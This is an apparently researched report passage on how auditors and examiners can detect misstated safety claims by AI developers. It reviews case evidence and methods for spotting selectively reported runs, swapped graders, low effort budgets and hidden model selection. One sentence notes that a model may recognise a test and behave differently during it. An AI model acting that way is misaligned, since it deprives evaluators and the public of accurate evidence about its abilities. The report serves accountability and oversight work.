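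Companies can also change auditors before a fraud comes out. Of the companies in the COSO study, 26% did so between their last honest accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of similar companies over the same period. A change of auditor is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it isn't a reliable warning sign, since roughly three-quarters of the accused companies kept their auditor.

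Sometimes an auditor simply does the job badly. In *CPA Audit Quality* (1989), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed accountants' audits of savings and loans in the Dallas district of the federal regulator. The report's subtitle refers to these audits' failure to "identify and report significant savings and loan problems". GAO recommended that the accountants' professional institute revise its guide for such audits and include specific steps to ensure their quality. Testifying for the institute that month, Chenok (1989) told the House banking committee that the institute was ready to help devise remedies.

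Better instructions can fix careless work, but they do less about an auditor who has a personal reason to please the client. At Lincoln Savings, the client later hired the partner who had audited it. That doesn't prove the earlier audits were flawed, but an auditor who might want such a job has a reason not to upset the client who could offer it. Judge Sporkin rejected the owners' argument that their auditors had backed the accounts, but by then Lincoln had collapsed and the owners had already benefited from the auditors' backing.

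Auditors can do better than this record suggests. Their share of the exposures that Dyck and colleagues studied rose from 6% before the Enron and WorldCom scandals to 24% afterwards. The economists link the rise to an auditing standard, approved in October 2002, that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, may have contributed as much as the standard by making other auditors fear the same fate.

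Surprise audits also seem to help. In ACFE's survey, organisations that carried them out had a median loss of $74,000 and caught frauds after a median of eight months, compared with $149,000 and sixteen months for those that didn't. The differences were smaller for ordinary external audits of accounts. Organisations with them had a median loss of $100,000 and took twelve months to detect fraud, compared with $150,000 and fifteen months for those without. Organisations that carry out surprise audits are probably careful in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it fits what is known about the savings and loans and Theranos, where executives prepared carefully for the inspections they expected.

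### How much stays hidden

All of these figures describe discovered frauds. If undiscovered frauds differ, for instance because the cleverest executives never get caught, lessons from the discovered ones could be misleading. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the fall of Arthur Andersen to try to measure how much fraud goes undiscovered.

In 2001 Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, all of its clients fell under suspicion and soon had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists and short sellers were looking for similar frauds. Andersen's former clients suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than other auditors' clients, for a reason that had little to do with their own conduct.

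The economists then made two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had been no more and no less likely to commit fraud than other companies. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud that Andersen's former clients had already begun. Call the share of companies committing fraud f and the normal chance that a fraud comes to light d. At companies with other auditors, the share exposed should be f × d. At former Andersen clients it should be f × 1, or simply f. Dividing the first by the second leaves d:

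d = (share exposed at other companies) ÷ (share exposed at former Andersen clients)

For example, if 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, then only a third of frauds normally come to light.

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. The estimated share of fraud that is normally detected was 29% for fraud that auditors exposed, 34% for corrections to published accounts (excluding clerical errors), 47% for shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud, and 52% for SEC enforcement cases. Their best single estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. From this, they calculate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

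Two comparisons support the first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. Most people would doubt it, given Andersen's reputation. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, although the conviction was overturned on appeal. The economists found that from 1998 to 2000 Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of misreporting. When they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had faded, the difference found during the scrutiny had disappeared. If Andersen's clients had been unusually prone to fraud, some difference should have remained.

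The second assumption is surely false, since no scrutiny finds everything, but it makes the estimate of hidden fraud conservative. If new auditors and journalists missed some of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the true value of d is lower than estimated and more fraud stays hidden.

A better objection to the headline estimate of 0.33 is that it combines 21 cases of fraud that auditors exposed with 168 corrections to accounts, which needn't involve fraud. A new auditor may also be quick to correct a doubtful entry when it can blame the previous firm. The lawsuits and SEC cases are closer to what most people mean by fraud, and they suggest that about half of it stays hidden, not two-thirds. The economists reply that these two measures overstate detection because the extra scrutiny fell mainly on the accounts, not on other kinds of deception. Either way, a large part of the fraud went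 undetected. None of these estimates separates out fraud by chief executives, which may well be harder to find than the rest.

A record free of proven accusations is therefore weak evidence of honesty, particularly for an AI developer, because safety claims have had far less scrutiny than company accounts.

### Whether independence can be repaired

Most of the evidence so far is observational. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how environmental auditors were selected and paid. Industrial plants there must have environmental audits, and under the existing system each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as companies choose and pay the auditors of their accounts.

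The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, 233 of these went into the new system, and the others carried on as before. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a fee that did not depend on the findings and was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors in the new system could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

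The experiment confirmed that under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the new system, Duflo and colleagues report, auditors told the truth more often and falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the standard. The plants then cut their pollution. Honest reports could have left pollution unchanged, but some plants evidently found it worthwhile to clean up once they could no longer buy a favorable report.

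Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, the difference between the two groups is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison in the COSO or ACFE data. Auditors in the same state and trade behaved differently when their incentives changed, which suggests that much of the false reporting came from how plants hired and paid them.

We can't tell from the experiment which change had the largest effect, because the plants got all of them together. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, and the central pool stops it from rewarding one, but neither gives auditors much reason to measure carefully. The repeat visits do, so a copy of the Gujarat system without them might produce independent auditors who still measure carelessly.

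Repeat inspections work well for pollution because a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare them with a fixed legal limit. Company accounts are harder to check, but many entries correspond to facts outside the company, such as a bank balance or whether a customer paid.

Only part of a safety evaluation can be checked this way. A second team with access to the right version of the model could repeat the test with the forty simulated networks and search the computer records for runs that the developer left out. The Gujarat method is less useful for judging whether the result crosses a threshold written in words, because it is hard to pay a bonus for accuracy when nobody can say what the accurate answer was.

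The Gujarat reform also relied on plants being unable to refuse the auditor they were randomly assigned. Outsiders mostly lack the power to impose an evaluator on frontier AI developers, which still largely choose their own.

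## What is known about misstated safety testing by AI developers

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator has publicly found that the leaders of a frontier AI developer knowingly falsified a safety evaluation. Former colleagues have accused one such leader, under oath, of dishonesty, and several states have accused his company of misleading the public about its testing. The cases with stronger proof involve smaller AI firms, whose products are easier to check. None of these cases closely resembles a misreported frontier evaluation, but together they show how far the available evidence can support an accusation.

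### A false report that the company admitted

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the regulator's investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid a trial if it kept to the terms.

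Cruise had earlier put its failure to tell regulators about the dragging down to confusion. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees, some of them senior, knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. Staff had planned to let officials see it for themselves in a video, but a bad internet connection probably kept them from seeing all of it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and didn't find that anyone had set out to mislead them.

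The later admission establishes that the report was false, but not which executives, if any, decided to leave out the dragging. Prosecutors announced no charges against individuals. The report described an accident rather than a test, but leaving out the dragging is much like leaving a bad test run out of a system card.

### Settlements without an admission

Evolv Technologies sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement bars unsupported claims about the scanners and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv replied that the case concerned its past marketing, not whether the scanners work.

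An earlier accusation against Evolv bears more directly on safety evaluations. A Mississippi university centre for sports venue security had tested the scanner and written a public and a private version of its report. According to the private version, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, said that Evolv had helped edit the public version, which left out such failures. Evolv defended keeping the details private, saying that publishing them would give attackers a blueprint.

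That defence has some merit, and an AI developer could say the same about a test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon. But the company that wants secrecy also benefits from it. A developer could address both concerns by showing the full results to customers or officials in confidence. The FTC settlement doesn't establish who edited the report, so the charge that Evolv used an outside test as cover remains an allegation.

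Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one serious fabrication per 100,000 summaries. The Texas attorney general alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. It paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and said it had represented the rate accurately.

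If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To support a claim of one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. Pieces could have done this, or it could have defined "severe" so narrowly that hardly anything qualified. The settlement doesn't show which it did or what its leaders knew.

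### What Murati and Toner said under oath

The most serious evidence about a frontier developer emerged in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, alleged that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission. In May 2026 his lawyers played a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

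Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided that a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). OpenAI and Microsoft had created the board to review potentially risky models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, Murati answered "No". She said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Altman testified the following week that he disagreed with Murati and three other former colleagues who had questioned his honesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

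Murati now runs a rival company, which is a reason for some caution about her account. But she criticised the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so she wasn't simply taking their side, and she said she checked his statement at the time. It is harder to tell whether Altman lied or misunderstood. Murati called the difference between the two men's accounts "misalignment" and described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Testimony from Kwon, or an email recording the legal advice, would be better evidence than her impression or Altman's denial.

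Even if Murati is right in every detail, the episode isn't control fraud, because the false statement went to a colleague and her testimony doesn't show that OpenAI told outsiders anything untrue about the model. She describes an attempt to get around a check. It failed because an executive senior enough to question the general counsel did so and then sent the model for review.

Helen Toner, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman, also testified by video deposition. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports her testimony that he did not give directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without the safety board's review. She said Altman told the directors that GPT-4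 Turbo didn't need a review. Altman rejected her assessment of him and blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Windows Central, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes the unapproved GPT-4 release as a Microsoft test in India. One director learned of it from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Altman's general denial presumably covers this accusation too, which is the easiest of the accusations to check because the committee's records should show how many enhancements it had approved by the date of the meeting.

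Toner's and Murati's accounts seem to conflict. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the New Yorker with identifying the model in Murati's account as GPT-4 Turbo, which Toner said had skipped review. Perhaps the review happened after the release, or Toner never heard about it, or they meant different models. The safety board's dated records would help more than another witness. Without those records, the claim that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review remains unconfirmed.

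David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was required. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that this was what happened. Schizer had no independent knowledge of the accusation, so his testimony isn't evidence that it is true. Musk's side was also paying him $1,500 an hour, but that is a smaller problem.

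### Altman's answers and the WilmerHale review

Altman's answers in court were mostly general. He said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie (Daily Journal, 2026, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*). On whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). None of these articles includes his account of what he told Murati about the lawyers' advice. Denying a general charge is weak evidence either way, since honest and dishonest executives would both do it.

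The jury also heard about a memo in which Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told the directors in 2023 that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman also disagreed with Sutskever's assessment. Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, saying he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. The memo is evidence that a close colleague had stopped trusting Altman, but the passages made public in court concern how he treated his executives, not the results of safety tests.

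Altman's possible gain is also hard to establish. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, and according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. He could have gained in other ways, but none of the trial coverage describes a witness linking a skipped review to a particular benefit to him.

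OpenAI's main reply to the 2023 accusations came before the trial. A committee of its directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the announcement, the firm found that the decision to dismiss him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors expressed full confidence in him.

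WilmerHale's finding about safety supports Altman less than it first appears to, because it addresses why the directors dismissed him, not whether what he had told them was true. A director could think a model is safe and still object to a false statement about whether anyone had reviewed it. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public announcement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them, had accurately described their reasons. The published findings therefore confirm that the directors distrusted him but don't establish whether they were right to. The full report might answer that question, but OpenAI published only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024).

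In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors made no finding on whether Altman had lied to Murati or the directors, so the verdict neither clears him of these accusations nor proves the testimony. Safety was not the central issue in the trial. The judge had warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

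Some of the best-known complaints about OpenAI concern the resources it gave to safety work. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, left in May 2024 and said that management had not given his team the resources promised. Fortune (2024) reported his criticism and a public response from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explaining the company's overall strategy. If Leike is right, OpenAI broke a promise about safety work. That may make its test results less trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that anyone falsified them.

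### Charges that no court has decided

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have followed them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Altman had said that the model was the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. According to the group, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

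The dispute is about what the framework meant. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said, as it had in the system card, that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, although it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him.

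To its credit, OpenAI published its reading of the rule when it released the model, so critics could object within days. But a company invites suspicion when it clarifies a rule just as the rule is about to constrain it, and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group was among the experts who confirmed that the model fell outside the rule. Nolan reports no evidence that the leaders knew their reading was wrong, or knew that the model was more autonomous than the system card said, so even a misreading would show only a broken commitment. The California attorney general's office told her that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

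In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of their complaints concern harm to children and vulnerable adults. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also told reporters that it works with outside experts who review its policies and the model's behaviour (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

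The states' suits are the closest any government has publicly come to accusing a frontier developer of misrepresenting its testing. But "adequate" is a matter of judgment, so the claim is as hard to prove false as "below the threshold". Consumer protection laws also often allow a state to win without proving that anyone meant to deceive, so the states could win every case without establishing what OpenAI's leaders knew. The documents the states obtain during the suits may be more useful than the verdicts, particularly if they include unpublished OpenAI test results.

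Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Critics, later joined by 60 British parliamentarians, said this delay broke commitments on openness that Google had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that the first release was experimental, that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers, and that it was honouring its commitments.

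Nobody disputes the dates, but the charge fails the first part of the test because not having published a report is different from making a false statement. The omission could become misleading if the company meanwhile told customers that the model had passed its tests. Late publication also weakens a check, because people are already using the model before outsiders can question the results. It is therefore worth recording when a system card appears as well as what it contains.

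The last case does not concern safety, but the alleged conduct fits the control fraud model better than that in the other cases. Nate was a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. In the indictment, they alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app was largely automated, when he knew that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand. They also alleged that he restricted access to the internal figures and told staff to keep the overseas workers secret. Saniger is presumed innocent.

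An engineer with access to Nate's purchase records could have counted how many orders human workers had completed. Most safety claims by frontier developers cannot be checked as simply.

### How many cases meet all five parts

The table applies the test to each case on the public evidence. A dash means that nothing public establishes or specifically alleges that part.

| Case | Strength of proof | Materially false | Leaders knew | Leaders directed it | Leaders gained | Checks disabled or used as cover |
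|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's crash report | Admitted | Yes | Knew of the dragging | — | — | — |
| Evolv's scanners | Settled, not admitted | Alleged | — | — | — | Alleged |
| Pieces's error rate | Settled, denied | Alleged | — | — | — | — |
| Altman's statement to Murati | Sworn, disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | — | Attempt disputed; review went ahead |
| What Altman told directors | Sworn and reported, disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | — | Disputed |
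| GPT-5.3-Codex | Alleged, denied | Disputed | — | — | — | — |
| States' suits against OpenAI | Alleged, denied | Alleged | — | — | Profit to the company alleged | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dates agreed, breach denied | No | — | — | — | Delay only |
| Nate's automation rate | Criminal charges | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |

None of the eight safety cases meets all five parts on admitted or proven facts. The charges against Nate's founder would meet all five if proven, but they concern a product's capabilities rather than its safety.

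Among the accusations against frontier developers, those about what Altman told Murati and the directors come closest to control fraud. He is accused of misinforming the people whose job was to check his decisions, which is how a control fraud might begin. To show that one took place, an investigator would also need evidence that OpenAI made a false safety claim to outsiders and that Altman knew it was false at the time.

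## Finding where leadership can change a safety claim

The table lists eight points at which a decision can change a safety claim, from planning the tests to publishing the system card. An auditor or investigator with access to internal records can compare those records with what the company published. A journalist without access can at least ask whether the records exist.

| Point | Who can alter it | Honest explanation that looks the same | Record that should exist | Discrepancy to look for |
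|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks staff test | Leaders, through budgets and deadlines; the head of testing | The danger seemed remote, or no good test existed | A dated test plan, with reasons for dropping anything | A danger named in the safety framework but absent from the system card |
| Effort to draw out the model's full ability | Leaders who allocate time and computing power; testing staff | More effort cost too much or had stopped helping | Settings for every run, and scores at several levels of effort | Much less effort in safety tests than in the tests used for marketing |
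| Model version | Leaders who set the release date; engineers who supply the model | Training continued after the tests | An identifier and date for each version tested and released | A released version newer or more capable than the tested one |
| Runs made and reported | Whoever runs the tests or compiles the results | The missing run had a technical fault | A log of every run started, with a reason for each exclusion | More runs in the computing records than in the report |
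| Grading | Staff who write the marking rules or choose an automated grader | The first grader was making mistakes | The model's original answers and every version of the marking rules | A new grader, brought in after a bad score |
| Reading of the threshold | Leaders and their safety advisers | The wording is ambiguous | An interpretation dated before the results | An interpretation that first appears after them |
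| Sign-off | The chief executive and a few others | Leaders had other evidence, or thought the advisers too cautious | The advisers' recommendation, the decision and the reasons | Approval dated before the results, or a recommendation that changed without new data |
| Published text | Leaders, lawyers and communications staff | The missing detail would help attackers | Every draft, with the names of those who edited it | A warning in the internal report that is missing from the system card |

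A discrepancy justifies further questions but doesn't prove fraud, and an examiner can usually test the innocent explanation. If staff discarded a run because a simulated network had crashed, the crash should appear in the log. Staff should also have discarded any run that had the same fault but made the model look safe.

### What a developer should write down

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, many of which match rows of the table. Under the standard, a system card should state which version of the model staff tested, which safeguards were on, how staff drew out the model's abilities, how many runs they made and whether anyone checked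 an automated grader against human experts.

A company that reports results only with safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody bypasses them.

For the later points, McCaslin and colleagues ask which results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether it had told a credible outsider this before testing. They also ask how long safety staff had to consider the results and whether there were notable disagreements. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

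The standard covers only reporting, so a company can meet every criterion and still have run a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a different reporting scheme, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as if it were evidence of a rigorous test. Such standards still help detect fraud because they replace one vague claim with many specific ones. A company that doesn't report how many runs it made hasn't lied about the number, but if it reports three and the computing records show twelve, it has to explain the discrepancy.

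System cards have left out much of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. None fully described how staff had drawn out the model's abilities or stated concretely what results would have proved its conclusions wrong. Outsiders need these details most, but the gaps aren't evidence of concealment, because the standard didn't exist when the companies wrote the cards, and the cards were among the most detailed of their time.

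There is still little official guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results and adversarial testing of safeguards. An examiner who thinks a company misread its own threshold will struggle to find an official rule that the company broke.

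### How hard the testers tried

The same model can get different scores from different testers if they use different prompts, scoring rules or assumptions about the attacker, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' scores change with the number of tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, that they can use on a task. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a software engineering test added only 0.3 points. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget,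 50 million tokens. When scores are still rising like this, they are only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer can't use them to show that the model is unable to do something.

They also found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. Testing every model with the same small budget therefore looks consistent but may miss much of the progress between models. A company could make this mistake honestly and still benefit from it.

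Changing a single setting can greatly affect a model's score. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.1 received feedback on its attempts and passed 15 of 60 trials on low reasoning effort and 23 of 60 on high. Without feedback, it passed 4 on low, 2 on medium and 11 on high. The numbers are small, but the drop from low to medium shows that more effort doesn't always produce a better score.

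A small token budget can also be reasonable. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports a joint testing exercise, describes a model that regularly hit its token limit. Much larger budgets would barely have improved its success rate on one set of hacking tasks, because it seemed to be using its tokens unproductively. An examiner should therefore ask for scores at several budgets and check whether they have levelled off.

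Another useful record is a positive control, a run of the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If a model that has broken into similar networks before also fails to break into the forty simulated ones, a low score is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability. The control is less reassuring if the new model can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Which runs count

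Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 8% of prompts. Staff run a 100-prompt test ten times, and the company publishes only the run with the fewest harmful answers. Let F(k) be the chance that a single run has k or fewer harmful answers. The chance that all n runs (here, ten) have more than k is (1 − F(k))ⁿ. Summing this over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of harmful answers in the published run.

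| Runs made | Average result of the lowest run | Chance that the lowest run is 4% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 25% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 61% |

With ten runs, the company can halve the apparent risk by publishing only the lowest result, which is a true number. Longer runs reduce this effect. With 1,000 prompts in each run, the lowest of ten results averages about 6.7%. The company could instead report honestly, without further testing, by pooling the ten short runs. This gives an estimate of about 8%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points.

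The calculation assumes that each run uses a fresh random sample of prompts, or that every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful answer. If staff reuse the same 100 prompts and the same eight fail every time, all ten runs have a failure rate of 8%, so choosing which run to report can't lower the rate. If sixteen of the prompts each fail half the time and the rest never do, the lowest rate in ten runs averages about 5%.

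Some safety tests vary more between runs than others. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a 100-prompt attack test five times on six models and reports variation between runs of up to 4.8 points either side of the average. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), the overall success rate of attacks stayed fairly stable over three runs of 60 cases. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that asking each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. An examiner needs to know how much a test's results vary before deciding how much a missing run matters.

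A company can also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let a few large companies do this. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's policy permitted the practice, and the ranking measured popularity, not safety. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

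Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a company made. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead examines how many hidden attempts a published result could survive. Similar versions tend to make similar mistakes, so each extra one adds less room for selection than an independent version would. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related versions gave as much room for selection as 5 to 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on a public leaderboard was better than the next, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden attempts.

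The same reasoning works for a safety claim. Suppose a card reports four harmful answers in 100 and a sceptic suspects that the true rate is 8%. If the sceptic is right, one honest run would look that good 9% of the time, so the result is modest evidence against the sceptic. If the company might have made three runs and reported the best, the chance rises to 25% and the evidence is weak. A result of one in 100 would be much stronger evidence, because even the best of ten runs would look that good only about 2% of the time.

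Choosing the best attempt is legitimate if the company then retests it on new questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two equally good systems whose developers tried different numbers of variants. Scoring the best variant on the same questions used to pick it inflated the result by 1.5 percentage points with three variants and 4 points with fifty. On new questions, the error was at most 0.4 points.

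Publishing the spread of results across repeated runs is even simpler, since a developer could do it in one line of a system card. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its tests four to eight times per model and reported the range "rather than a run we chose".

### How the answers are graded

Staff can't read every answer in a large test, so they often use another AI model to decide which ones are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four such graders on the same 596 answers, each already labelled by three people. The figures imply that, by majority vote, the human labellers judged about 45% of the answers harmful. A classifier trained for the job flagged about 53%. Three general-purpose models told to grade the answers flagged about 36%, 8% and 3%.

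A company could therefore report a harm rate of 53% or 3% for the same answers. The three general-purpose graders were small, freely available models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a frontier developer's graders should do better, though they still need checking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared automated graders with more than 6,600 human labels on answers to adversarial attacks. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance.

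Many of the errors in that study made attacks look more successful than they were. Bad grading can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, so a poor grader alone is no sign of dishonesty. It is more suspicious if a company replaces its grader only when it dislikes the scores.

Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%. A grader that grades 80% of their answers correctly could still report a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

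How staff count failures matters as much as how they spot them. If a harmful prompt works on 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries it 392 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. The same model can therefore fail on 1% of attempts and on 98% of prompts, if each is tried 392 times. A reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which measure the company used, and a change from the second to the first would look like a huge improvement in safety.

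The form of the questions can also hide progress. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer, and OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The first format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI's choice of format looks honest, because it disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after o3's system card came out.

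The best protection is to keep the original answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless they logged the experiment in fine detail. If the original answers are available, an examiner can have experts regrade a random sample without needing access to the model.

### Why the last three decisions need few accomplices

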